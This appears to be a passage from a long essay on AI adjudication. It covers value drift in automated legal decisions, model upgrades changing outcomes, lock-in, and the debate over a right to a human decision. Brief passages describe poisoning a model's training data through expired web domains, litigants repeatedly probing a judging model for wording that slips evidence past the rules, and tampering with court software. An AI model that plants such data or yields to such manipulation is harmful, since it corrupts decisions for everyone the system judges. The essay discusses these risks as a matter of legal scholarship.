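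Like a model's stated reasons, a judge's written opinion is not very trustworthy evidence of how the decision was made. Posner told the Chicago audience that a model's stated reasons may not be what motivated its decision. He also said that models learn from the "official story" of the law, in which judges present their decisions as the product of rules alone. A judge moved by sympathy for a war crimes defendant is unlikely to say so in the judgment. If stated reasons are unreliable for both judges and models, it makes more sense to look at how their decisions change when the facts change.

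The experiments differ in how much they reveal about this. The war crimes study varied one fact that should matter and one that should not, so it shows something about what GPT-4o's decisions depended on. Arbel's trials work the same way. JusticeAxis checks whether a model reaches the court's outcome and gives no credit for its argument, so that fluent writing can't earn points. It therefore cannot distinguish a model that understands why an offender deserves leniency from one that has only learned how courts usually treat such offenders.

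Tu and colleagues also built a system that was at least partly of the second kind. They gave Qwen, one of the weaker models in their tests, procedures for establishing the facts and a library of "skills" recording how courts had tended to respond to particular circumstances. The number of cases in which it came closest to the court rose from 70 to 109. Most of the gain probably came from better fact-finding, because removing the library's entries about circumstances lowered the total by only four. But those entries link circumstances to outcomes with no explanation of why the circumstances should matter.

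This may make no difference to a defendant who gets the right sentence, but it matters when a case has the usual features without the usual reason. Suppose a system has learned that courts excuse drivers who speed with an injured passenger. It will rightly excuse Hart's driver with the bleeding man, but it may also excuse a driver whose passenger has a nosebleed, or one who is speeding away from the hospital. A system that excuses the first driver because a life outweighs a small risk to others would treat the other two differently. Researchers could test for this by writing pairs of cases that share the features courts usually mention but differ in whether the reason applies. Human judges should take the same test, since some of the magistrates in Texas might fail it.

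## How can value drift be told from error and from legitimate change?

Value drift is a change in the values the law expresses when applied, that no one with authority to change the law has made. A system that excuses a speeding driver because of a passenger's nosebleed has made a mistake, but a single mistake is not drift. To find drift, someone has to compare many decisions over time and then work out who, if anyone, chose the change.

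### Mistakes, old biases and lawful changes

Single mistakes tend to go in different directions, so a system may be too harsh in one case and too lenient in the next, sometimes on identical facts. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three language models by repeatedly asking them the same 500 legal questions. One model gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, another to 43.0% and the third to 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of opposing answers and found no unsound analysis, so many of the questions were probably close. Asking each question once in January and once in June would therefore have produced many changed answers even if the models had not drifted.

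Drift may not involve any mistakes. Suppose a statute allows two to six years in prison for an offence, and a system's sentences for typical offenders average three years at first but later average five. Every sentence is lawful. Blass, in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, points out that courts of appeal check whether an individual decision was acceptable. A system could therefore change the whole pattern of decisions without giving anyone a ground for appeal.

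A steady bias that was there from the start doesn't show up as change. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which two AI systems each answered 30 questions about contracts twelve times. One system gave the same answer every time to 24 of the questions, and three of those answers were wrong. The other did so for 25 questions, and four of those answers were wrong. Monitoring that looks only for change would never catch such errors. Whether such a bias counts as drift depends on what the system is compared with. Its behaviour has not changed over time, but from its first day it may have decided differently from the officials it replaced.

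Lawful change can be as abrupt as drift. When the Dutch Council of State abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the childcare benefit law, outcomes for parents changed sharply under the same statute. But a court with authority over the question had made that change in public. A program that continued to require full repayment after that would have departed from the law.

### Drift from what?

Suppose the speed limit in a town is 50 km/h, and for twenty years the police have ignored speeds up to 56. The town then installs a camera that fines every driver who reaches 51. Whether the values in the applied law have drifted depends on whether the baseline is the written limit or the way the police enforced it.

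| Baseline | What someone has to find out | Is fining at 51 drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted purpose | Why lawmakers chose 50, and whether they expected some tolerance | No, if they wanted nobody above 50. Yes, if they chose 50 to keep traffic below about 56 |
| Past practice | Whom the police actually fined | Yes, by 6 km/h |
| What courts would now decide | How a judge would rule if a driver fined at 51 appealed | Probably not, unless courts require a margin for measurement error |
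| The public's considered view | What residents think after hearing about accidents, fines and how the camera works | Perhaps not outside a school, but yes on an empty road at night |

Whether the change is legitimate also depends on who chose the threshold. If a council with power over enforcement debated it and voted for 51, the council changed the law's application legitimately, even if drivers dislike the result. If the installer left the camera on its default setting, the fines are the same, but nobody with authority made the choice.

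All four baselines have weaknesses. Few legislatures record what they thought about a driver doing 53. Past practice is the easiest to measure, but the police may have ignored drivers doing 56 only when they knew them. Judges rarely hear cases about small fines, so someone has to predict their rulings. Residents asked the day after the first fines arrive will not give a considered view.

For a standard such as "reasonable," the best default benchmark seems to be what courts would now decide, because the legislature left it to those applying the word to update its meaning. For a numerical limit, the enacted text and purpose deserve more weight, because lawmakers set the number themselves. A departure from past practice is a good reason to investigate, but it can't establish that anything has gone wrong.

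### Frozen meanings

Suppose a statute lets a landlord clear out an apparently abandoned flat after making "reasonable efforts" to reach the tenant. In 2015 a programmer encodes this as requiring two letters and a phone call. Ten years later most judges would also expect a text message, but the program still approves landlords who never sent one, even though nobody decided to favour landlords. As Hildebrandt argued, the programmer's interpretation stays fixed until somebody changes the code.

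Human judges change without anyone arranging it, because they grow older, meet new situations and eventually retire. Van Grunsven (2026) thinks automated adjudication loses more than this gradual change. Building on the philosopher Iris Murdoch, *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* argues that law can help people get better at perceiving what matters morally, and that automated adjudication disrupts this.

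Language models freeze a law's meaning less consistently than code does. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine model configurations on cases governed by either an old or a new version of a statute. All nine scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law cases. The GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families also did worse on the old-law cases. This is almost the reverse of freezing a law's old meaning, but it can be just as unfair. Someone whose accident happened before an amendment is often entitled to the earlier law, and a model that applies the later one ignores the effective date the legislature chose.

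### One model replaces another

An agency that rents a language model will eventually have to move to a newer one. In the car accident case in *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-4o followed the law in 90% of its decisions, its successor GPT-4.1 in 50%, and GPT-5 in 100%. GPT-4.1 was right every time under the modern standard and wrong every time under the old place-of-accident rule, possibly because it defaulted to the law of the parties' shared home state. A court in a state that keeps the old rule would have switched to the modern approach by installing GPT-4.1 and switched back by installing GPT-5, which would be a clear case of drift.

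Other features of a model's decisions also vary. When Posner and Saran repeated their war crimes experiment fourteen times with various models and settings, precedent nearly always mattered much more than sympathy. But in one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to uphold the conviction of a sympathetic defendant.

To separate such changes from ordinary noise, researchers can first measure how often a model's judgments change when it repeats the same task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) did this for models that score items, by checking how many items moved into or out of the top 30% when the same version scored them again. Changing the version added 12 to 35 percentage points to that movement, depending on the model family. The direction was unpredictable. A more capable DeepSeek model was more lenient than the one it replaced, while a newer GPT model was stricter. These models were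 grading items, not deciding lawsuits, but a court could use the same method before upgrading its model.

Part of the variation comes from training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion at successive points in their training. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and measured drift as the change in a stance's average probability between two points in training. When they trained a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations, neutrality on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training steps. When they trained the same model on synthetic instructions, neutrality rose by only 0.01 and support rose by 0.15.

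A developer could choose between two such datasets for reasons unrelated to law and still change the leanings of a court's next model. But the measure here compares the model with its own earlier state, so it can show only that the model has changed, not whether it has moved away from the law.

Carissa Chen, a student of economics and law, looked for instability in how AI models interpret law. According to Harvard Law School, Chen put 100 historical questions of interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. The same model could give a different answer to an identical question a few months later. Irrelevant context also had an effect, as when a statement that red is the best colour in the world influenced whether a model called a tomato a vegetable.

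The tomato result is noise, and a court could reduce it by fixing the wording of its prompts. The change over months is a better candidate for drift. At a panel on the study, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked whether the problem came from language models themselves or from how companies deploy them. Deployment probably explains much of the change over time, because a company can update a model without changing the product's name. A court could avoid such updates by keeping its own fixed copy, but it would then have the problem of frozen meaning.

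Chen also cited research by Google scientists suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data by spending $60 on expired web domains. If that fact influenced a judgment, the person who planted it would have caused the change without any authority to do so.

Chen argued that a person would probably answer the tomato question the same way in six months. That is plausible for tomatoes, but for harder questions somebody would have to test people too, as the disagreements among Texas magistrates suggest. Chen also suggested, more hopefully, that agreement across many models, prompts and conditions might reveal ordinary meaning, as it does when they all call a car a vehicle. This could provide a cheap public baseline for easy questions, but it would be less useful for close ones, where models are less likely to agree and drift is more likely to matter.

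### Lock-in

*"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) explains why outdated legal software may not be updated. Judge-made law evolves through many small decisions, each slightly different from the last. Once an institution has turned those decisions into software, any change needs a budget, staff and political attention, and groups that benefit from the current version may lobby to keep it. The limits that software imposes are also less visible than a statute, so people may take them for the natural way of doing things.

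Crootof doubts that a human with the power to override the system would solve this. Institutions usually intend overrides for exceptions. Suppose a system counts only spouses as "family" for compassionate leave, and an official occasionally overrides it for an unmarried couple. If half the applicants are unmarried a generation later, the unfair result is no longer an exception, and an official who overrode it every time would in effect be abolishing the system.

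Lock-in can be deliberate, and Crootof compares this to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. A society might want software to preserve a protection that later officials would be tempted to erode. But whoever controls the software at the time chooses what to preserve, whether a company or a temporary majority in the legislature.

The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Crootof cites, has proposed replacing AI judges every three years so that they keep up with changing attitudes. This would help with frozen meanings, but each new judge could cause the kind of accident that GPT-4.1 would have caused. The proposal therefore makes sense only if somebody tests each new judge before it starts work.

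Systems that look up their own past decisions can become locked in in another way. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave seven models written rules, a request to approve or deny, and some earlier cases. In four of the models, new decisions shifted towards the recorded outcomes of those cases, by 39.1 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When the researchers reversed the stored outcomes in a system that retrieved its own examples, DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points towards the reversed outcomes. Wrongful denials in an agency's first year could therefore lead to more in its second.

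The largest Claude and GPT models showed no such pull, but the facts of earlier cases still affected them. After reading about cases that deserved approval, without being told the outcomes, they approved fewer new requests, perhaps because the new applicants looked weaker by comparison.

### People adapt

Applied law can also change when neither the system nor the courts have changed. Blass borrows the term behavioural equivalence from computer science, where two systems are equivalent if a given observer can't tell them apart. For example, one program might add 47 and 85 by carrying digits, and another by adding 1 to 47 eighty-five times. They are equivalent to a user who sees only the answer, but not to a programmer who also sees how long each one takes.

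Blass argues that replacing a judge with a program that perfectly copied the judge's rulings could still change outcomes "because people work it differently". The evidence comes from reforms that didn't involve AI. In 1984 the US Congress tried to reduce disparities between judges' sentences. Blass reports that the reform unexpectedly led most defendants to accept plea deals rather than risk a guideline sentence at trial. When some legislatures capped compensation for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases, lawyers found new ways to calculate economic losses, and awards for those losses rose dramatically.

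These examples show that the effect also occurs without software, but software may strengthen it. Someone with access to the same model that will assess a claim can try a thousand versions of it first, which a lawyer cannot do with a judge. Blass imagines litigants discovering a form of words that reliably gets second-hand testimony admitted as evidence. The rule against such testimony would remain in force but would no longer exclude much of it. Running old cases through the system again would not reveal this, because only the claims have changed. Someone has to study the kinds of claims and arguments people are bringing.

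### Does automation change what people want from justice?

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), the legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman argue that automated adjudication could change the values by which people judge the law. They contrast equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with codified justice, which puts standardization first.

They think AI favours codified justice. Governments adopt AI because it is cheap and at least looks impartial, and the companies selling it have an incentive to dwell on the failings of human judges. People become disillusioned with discretion and start to expect uniformity. Lawmakers then adapt the law to what machines do well, which makes more automation attractive. For example, American murder law sometimes requires a "malignant heart", a moral idea that is hard to measure. A legislature that wanted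 to automate murder cases could replace it with something easier to record.

The claim about cost is the best supported. The Nation (2026) reports that AI-judged cases in Beijing take an average of 40 days from registration to resolution, with 37-minute hearings, and that litigants reportedly accept 98% of the rulings without appeal. The acceptance rate is harder to interpret than the speed without the rate for human judges in similar cases, since people may also accept a ruling because an appeal would cost more than they could win.

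The link between AI and codified justice is weaker than it was in 2019 because language models can weigh individual circumstances, though some experiments have found them formalist. A government could now buy a system that considers remorse or hardship, but it might still prefer one that doesn't, because uniform decisions are easier to defend.

There is much less evidence that people's values change. Crootof cites an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more an AI was involved in it. This shows that the shift Re and Solow-Niederman predict had not yet happened among those participants. It doesn't refute their prediction, which is about what happens after years of exposure. Surveys repeated over time, in places with and without automated courts, would be a better test.

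Sport is a rough comparison. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, applies the argument to video refereeing in football. Video is generally used to settle yes-or-no questions, such as whether a goal counts, while the referee has the final say on penalties and sendings-off, where fairness matters as well as the rule. The reviewer sees a risk that video will push refereeing towards codified justice, but thinks it is too soon to say whether that would be good for the game. In baseball, most fans still wanted umpires to make the first call.

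Lawmakers sometimes give up discretion for uniformity. Re and Solow-Niederman mention the US federal sentencing guidelines and the tables used to decide disability claims as examples. Both came before modern AI, so a similar reform in the future would not prove that automation had caused it. Re and Solow-Niederman do not consider the shift from discretion to uniformity inevitable.

Drift becomes much harder to measure if automation also changes the law or the public's values. A legislature that openly removes the "malignant heart" from murder law has changed it lawfully. And if the public has come to prefer codified justice because of the system, comparing the system with the public's considered view will show no drift. A dated record of what people thought before automation, and why, would at least reveal the change. It would not settle which view was better, since people who lose faith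 in discretion may have learned something true about biased judges.

### A worked measurement

Suppose an agency uses a system to decide whether landlords have made reasonable efforts to reach their tenants. When the agency adopts the system, a panel of judges independently decides 200 cases, answering yes or no in each, and the system matches the panel in 180. Five years later, a new panel decides the same 200 cases as if the facts had just occurred. Nobody has changed the system, so it gives the same 200 answers, but it matches the new panel in only 160. The system has drifted from what courts would now decide, with disagreements doubling from 20 cases to 40, even though it has not drifted from past practice.

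The drop of 20 could result from different amounts of change. The new panel may have rejected 20 answers that the old panel accepted and agreed with it about the rest. Or it may have rejected 40 that the old panel accepted and accepted all 20 that the old panel rejected, so the panels disagree about 60 cases. Even then, a split at least this uneven would occur only about one time in seventy if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way.

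A greater worry is that agreement might have dropped because the new panel has different judges. The agency can check this by convening two panels at the start. If the second panel had matched the system in only 172 cases, eight fewer than the first, the choice of judges alone could account for a difference of that size, and less of the later drop would need another explanation.

The judges' reasons help with the rest. In the simpler version, 20 mismatches were there from the beginning and 20 are new. The original 20 may be errors or a bias in the system, but they are not evidence of any change since. If 12 of the new ones follow from a supreme court ruling in the third year, the law changed legitimately and the agency failed to update its system. The other eight may reflect a new sense of what is reasonable, or only who was on the panel. The direction of the new mismatches also matters.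 If the system favours the landlord in 17 of the 20, the balance between landlords and tenants has probably shifted, whereas an even split would look more like noise.

The agency should also give both the panel and the system some recent cases, because none of the original 200 can involve a landlord who has learned which two letters and phone call the program will accept.

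## Why should a human decide at all?

The agency in the last example needs judges to check its system from time to time, but it could still let the system decide every case. A right to a human decision would go further. A 2026 conference paper, *The right to human decision*, distinguishes three forms of it: a right to contest an automated decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a person decide from the start, and a ban on any use of machines for some kinds of decision. Governments covering most of the world's population have endorsed some form of this right, but *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, found that no jurisdiction had clearly justified it.

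### Judge the ruling, not the judge

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Volokh proposes that whether a machine should judge cases should depend on its rulings, not on how it produces them. His Modified John Henry Test is named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers complete the same tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing whose they are. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. For judging, the experts grade each opinion by whether it persuades them that the result is right.

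Volokh imagines a Judge Hal, which applies legal rules that programmers gave it, and a Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedents. If Robby's opinions persuade experts more often, Volokh would prefer Robby, even though nothing it does resembles following a rule. Anyone who wants compassionate rulings can ask the experts to grade for compassion. Volokh compares appointing an AI judge to a law firm making an associate a partner once it has checked enough of the associate's drafts to stop checking them.

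Persuasion is a risky measure, since models can argue well for opposite answers, as Coan and Surden's two models did on the Third Amendment. Volokh answers that anyone an opinion really persuaded must think it correct, so they can't consistently call its author a bad judge. That is fair, but the experts should at least read the best opposing opinion before they grade, or the test will reward advocacy.

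The test measures accuracy as experts judge it. People who want a human to decide for other reasons usually point to something the test doesn't measure.

### Unusual cases

In a story that Huq retells, an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Cases like hers suggest an argument from accuracy:

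1. Every automated system will meet cases that its designers did not foresee.
2. The person affected often knows what makes the case unusual.
3. A human reviewer can listen to that person and correct the result.
4. A right to a human decision therefore makes decisions more accurate.

Huq objects that a reviewer who can correct wrong refusals can also overturn right ones. Suppose a housing program refuses 2,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly, and reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones. If everyone appeals, the reviewers fix 160 errors and make 180 new ones. If only 150 of the wrongly refused and 300 of the rightly refused appeal, the reviewers fix 120 errors and make 30 new ones. The benefit therefore depends on who appeals, and Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict that better than the strength of a person's case does.

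One objection is that the two kinds of error are not equally bad. If wrongly refusing a family is five times as bad as housing one that did not quite qualify, making 180 new errors to fix 160 is justified. Huq anticipates this and points out that a benefit given to an undeserving applicant could have gone to a needy one. That is convincing for a fixed stock of flats but less so for a payment that everyone who qualifies can receive.

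Huq also thinks a hearing is often pointless when the law is a rule, because a rule lists the relevant facts in advance and anything new the person says can't count. But Huq underestimates how often people disagree about what a rule covers. South Africa's income threshold looked like such a rule until somebody had to decide whether a sister's gift for a funeral was income.

Huq more generally advises repairing the system for everybody instead of correcting one case at a time. But an agency first has to find out what is wrong, and Huq accepts that individual review may help it do so. That gives the agency a reason to offer appeals, but it doesn't quite explain why Taylor has a right to one.

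### Being heard

People may want a hearing even if it will not change the result. Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, argues that in all but trivial or routine cases, due process should include a chance to explain one's case, a judgment by a human, an explanation of that judgment and an appeal. The case for the human judgment is roughly this:

1. A state that punishes people or takes away their income owes them a hearing by someone who can understand what the decision means to them.
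2. To understand this, the decision-maker must be able to experience things like need, shame and the boredom of prison.
3. A machine can imitate such experiences but does not have them.
4. A machine therefore cannot give people the hearing they are owed.

Pasquale acknowledges that no highest court seems to have decided whether due process requires a human. But American courts have insisted on some hearing even when little is at stake. In *Goss v. Lopez*, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that a school must let students give their side of the story before suspending them for ten days.

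Huq doubts that a claimant gets more respect from a person than from a machine, which at least shows no contempt. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may examine someone's failings in public, rank that person within minutes and dislike them for bad reasons. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human listener may be a habit of our time that our children will not share. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), the law professor Cary Coglianese adds that many people already prefer to sell a car through an app, and that customers who have used eBay's automated dispute tool are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute.

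The evidence so far suggests that people want human judges. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions research in which people saw human judges as fairer than AI judges. Selling a car is a poor comparison for going to court, because the seller can walk away from a bad offer.

One compromise is to let claimants choose between a machine and a person, since some dread the welfare office and others want to be heard. Pasquale is mainly concerned about the state paying people to choose the machine. He imagines a disability scheme that pays an extra $20 a month to anyone who lets the state monitor their social media. A machine-learning program then decides whether they are fit for work, and they cannot appeal.

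On a libertarian view, adults should be free to accept the deal. But whether it is a good one depends on the program's error rate, which the claimant has no way of knowing. Suppose a wrongly ended benefit of $1,000 a month takes six months to restore. If the program has a 5% chance each year of making that mistake, the expected loss is $300 a year, against a gain of $240. At 1%, the expected loss is only $60 and the deal looks good. The claimant may also need the $20 a month too much to refuse.

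Pasquale would reject the deal at either rate, because the state granted the chance to make one's case to a person along with the money. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the US Supreme Court refused to let governments create property rights that they could take away without fair process. Pasquale thinks a side payment would let them do this indirectly. This is a good reason to forbid the sale of hearings, even for someone who doubts that every hearing needs a human.

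### Reasons that moved the decision

Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, answers Volokh on ground that seems to favour machines. The chapter sets equity and mercy aside and relies on a thin idea of the rule of law, taken largely from Lon Fuller. On this idea, laws must be general, public, clear and reasonably stable, and officials must act in accordance with them. A machine that never tires or takes bribes should do well by this measure. But Tasioulas thinks the point of these requirements is to respect people's ability to reason about what to do, and that this makes it important how officials reach their decisions:

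1. The rule of law requires officials to be guided by the law, so a result that merely happens to match it is not enough.
2. The law guides a decision only if legal reasons help to produce it.
3. A program can write a legal justification that played no part in producing its decision.
4. A persuasive opinion therefore does not show that a program has met the requirement.

Tasioulas describes an image program that usually distinguished wolves from huskies correctly, but did so by checking for snow in the picture rather than by any feature of the animal. Lex Machina, a legal program, apparently predicts the outcome of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using data such as the names of the judges and law firms. Even if all its predictions were correct, nobody should lose a patent because of who represented them.

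Volokh replies that human judges' opinions do not reliably report why they ruled as they did either. Huq adds that officials often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

Tasioulas responds to the complaint that real judges fall short of the ideal by arguing that a human judge can at least be moved by the law, so it makes sense to hope for this from a judge but not from a machine. This won't comfort a litigant whose judge was moved by dislike. The argument also depends on the assumption that no machine could be sensitive to legal reasons, which is harder to take for granted now that some models respond to precedent and disregard sympathy in experiments.

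### Someone who answers for it

Suppose a program could show that legal reasons had produced its decision. Tasioulas thinks something would still be missing:

1. People have reason to want whoever decides their case to take responsibility for that particular decision.
2. Taking responsibility requires the ability to weigh reasons and commit oneself to a conclusion.
3. A program cannot commit itself to anything, and its designers answer only for the system as a whole.
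4. Nobody therefore takes responsibility for a program's decision as a judge does for a ruling.

Volokh values a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound results, so in his view a machine that produces such results by other means doesn't need them. Defenders of automation can also argue that people remain responsible, because they chose the training data and decided to use the system.

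Tasioulas agrees that these people are responsible, but for the system rather than for its individual decisions. A minister who approved a benefits system can explain why the government bought it, but probably not why it refused a particular woman, whereas a judge who refused her has considered her case and can take responsibility for the decision. Tasioulas suggests that losing litigants can value this even when they think the judge was wrong. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders wanted a human judge even knowing that a human might make more errors, though Dhami herself would prefer the algorithm.

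The offenders' preference does not prove that the value is real, but it is hard to dismiss as a mistake about accuracy, since they had already taken accuracy into account. Tasioulas leaves open how much accuracy is worth giving up for an answerable judge. The argument also does not support having an official sign a program's decisions unread, because that official is named on the decision but has weighed nothing.

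### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer an argument from democracy that would apply even to a machine that judged better than any human:

1. In a democracy, judgment is something that citizens do to one another, as part of governing themselves.
2. Those who judge should therefore be open to judgment themselves, and feel its effects as others do.
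3. A machine cannot stand trial or suffer a punishment.
4. Judgment by a machine is therefore not self-government, however accurate it is.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror and a defendant can each look at the other and think that their roles might have been reversed.

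Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For instance, people who could never face prison might hand out long sentences carelessly, so it is wise to have people who could face it set the sentences. But a machine might be careful for some other reason, which would achieve the same end without role-reversal.

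Human judges do not always meet the condition either. A judge who orders a foreigner's deportation is usually a citizen, whom the state can't deport. The judges who heard the South African grant case are very unlikely ever to need R370 a month. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could say that these judges might have been born poor or foreign, but that stretches the condition from being subject to such a judgment to being able to imagine being subject to one.

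In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) defend the idea by connecting it with mercy. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. A program can produce a lenient sentence, and the stronger models in Tu and colleagues' tests often matched lenient courts. So the claim about mercy must be that leniency counts as mercy only when it comes from someone who might have needed it. Huq objects that mercy is a gift, and nobody has a right to a gift. That is true, but a person could still have a right to a judge who can give it.

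### The last word on what the law means

The arguments so far have concerned the relationship between a decision-maker and the person judged. An argument from the separation of powers starts from the relationship between branches of government:

1. The executive should not have the last word on the meaning of laws that limit its own power.
2. An agency that encodes a law settles what it means in every case the program decides.
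3. If appeals go back to the same program, or to a reviewer who must accept its reading, nobody outside the executive interprets the law.
4. Someone independent of the executive must therefore be able to overrule the program.

Robodebt shows why this matters: the tribunal's rulings helped the people who appealed, but the executive's reading of the law still governed everyone else.

The conclusion requires an independent reviewer, who need not be human. A court could use its own machine, bought from a different supplier, to overrule the agency's. Huq makes a similar point about the state's general need to be able to correct itself. A human who makes the final decision can keep the law open to revision and stop lawmakers from controlling it completely, but other institutions might do this too.

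Whether a machine can be independent depends on who can change it. Volokh, who is otherwise relaxed about AI judges, takes the danger of tampering seriously. An outsider could hack the program, a designer could sell secret access to it, or its manufacturer could be a frequent litigant with a reason to alter it. People can bribe or threaten human judges too, but only one at a time. If every courtroom used the same program, one alteration could change the law for the whole country overnight. Volokh also thinks that AI judges would generally need special constitutional authorization in the United States, so the public would at least have to debate the risk first.

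### A right to a better decision

Huq rejects two further grounds for a human decision. The first is that the state should judge people on their own conduct and not on statistics about people like them. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time, and its owner, who is out, believes for that reason that it is blue now. A friend who has just walked past it believes the same. Both may be right, but only the friend's belief depends on what the screen was showing. Huq accepts that when the state assigns blame, evidence that depends in this way on what happened has a special role in deterring misconduct. But a machine can use such evidence, and officials often rely on generalisations.

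The other argument for human decisions is that machines give more power to governments and large companies, which already have a lot. Huq shares this worry but doubts that individuals can correct the imbalance by asking for human decisions one by one.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The system would have to use sound training data, meet common standards of performance and respect due process, privacy and equality. Coglianese agrees that people should have a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, and thinks they may eventually demand that machines decide. An asylum seeker might already have reason to demand this. Tasioulas mentions a study of American asylum cases, randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

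"Better" has a clear meaning when someone can check the answer. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which dropped a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents and returned to human choices, which found far fewer. Workers can dig up a pipe to see whether it is defective, but there is no such check for whether a landlord made "reasonable efforts". Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, argues that enthusiasts for algorithmic judging misunderstand hard cases by assuming that law is more certain and determinate than it is. Lucy concludes that their proposals would replace adjudication as we know it instead of improving it.

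Huq is cautious about letting machines apply standards. He focuses mainly on high-volume decisions, such as those on welfare and bail, in which a machine can learn to predict something from past records. He says machines should not make decisions with a moral element, and most standards have one. But he bases this limit on what machines could do in 2020, not on anything people are owed. Language models have since become much better at such decisions, which weakens the limit, and Huq offers little to replace it.

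Shany (2023) considers the right to a human decision under international law, comparing the arguments for it with those that supported earlier additions to the list of human rights. This comparison could show that the right is ready for legal recognition without refuting Huq's criticism of its foundations. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is as critical as Huq and concludes that the right has failed on all its aims, from accuracy to dignity. But he still wants people involved, with the law protecting human agency before, after and "above" the automated process, whether or not a person is also placed inside it.

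### A machine that experts cannot tell from a good judge

A hypothetical machine passes a harder test than Volokh's. Experts read its rulings mixed with those of an excellent judge, including rulings on standards and on very strange facts, and can never tell which are which. A tenant loses her belongings because the machine finds that her landlord made reasonable efforts to reach her. She knows the excellent judge might well have ruled the same way. What could she still complain about?

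She can't complain about accuracy, because the thought experiment rules that out. A real court would be less sure of the machine's accuracy. A machine that fails badly in one case in a thousand has about a 74% chance of getting through 300 test cases without a failure, so testing is most likely to miss failures in unusual cases. Excellent judges have blind spots too, but a machine's would affect every court that used it.

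The demand for reasons that actually produced the decision is also much weaker if the experts can vary the facts and see whether the ruling changes. They might change the number of letters the landlord sent, then the tenant's accent, then whether the landlord knew she was in hospital. If the ruling changes whenever a good legal reason applies and never otherwise, it is hard to argue that legal reasons play no part in it. Someone might still want to look inside the machine, but that is a reason to develop better tools for inspecting it rather than to have a human judge decide.

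The machine's decision partly meets her wish to be heard, because the machine took account of everything she said and her arguments could have changed the result. But the machine has never had a home to lose. If the court had told her that a person was deciding and she later learned that a machine had, she would probably feel cheated, even though the ruling would be identical. That feeling deserves some weight and supports a right to opt out, but it does not justify requiring a human decision for a neighbour who would prefer the machine.

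According to the role-reversibility argument, self-government requires judges who could be defendants. The thought experiment doesn't weaken this argument, because the argument doesn't depend on the quality of the rulings. For the same reason, the thought experiment can't make the argument more convincing to someone who doubts it.

The strongest argument for having a person decide is the one from responsibility. A machine that matches excellent judges will sometimes be wrong, as they are. If it was wrong about the tenant, nobody looked at her case and decided that she should lose. This is a strong reason to have a person decide when the stakes are high, but a weak one for a parking fine, where few people care who is responsible for the decision.

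The concern about separation of powers also remains, because the experts examined the rulings, not who owns the machine. If a tenant's landlord were the government, and the government also maintained the machine, she could reasonably object however good its past rulings were.

Experts can recognise a good ruling because they, or the people who taught them, have had to make such rulings. Tasioulas worries that people will lose this ability if they only discuss cases and never decide them. If a country gave every case to the machine, it might find a generation later that nobody could tell whether the machine still ruled well. To avoid this, the country would have to keep sending some real cases to human judges, even if the machine could decide them just as well.

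## What does the law now require of human review?

Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* compares how different countries would treat two imaginary refusals. In the first, based on a Dutch case, a restaurant owner applies through an online platform for financial help during the pandemic. The platform shows her a page saying that she does not qualify. It gives no reasons and does not let her correct the form, and when she asks the responsible office, it tells her that the page was a formal refusal. In the second, a woman applies for a licence to run a newspaper kiosk. An AI program gives the local authority an opinion on her application, and the authority turns her down.

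Lawmakers have mostly written the rules on human review for people like the restaurant owner, whose case no official saw. The kiosk applicant usually has fewer rights because, on paper, an official decided her case. But if that official signed whatever the program recommended, she got no more human attention than the restaurant owner did.

### Constitutional limits

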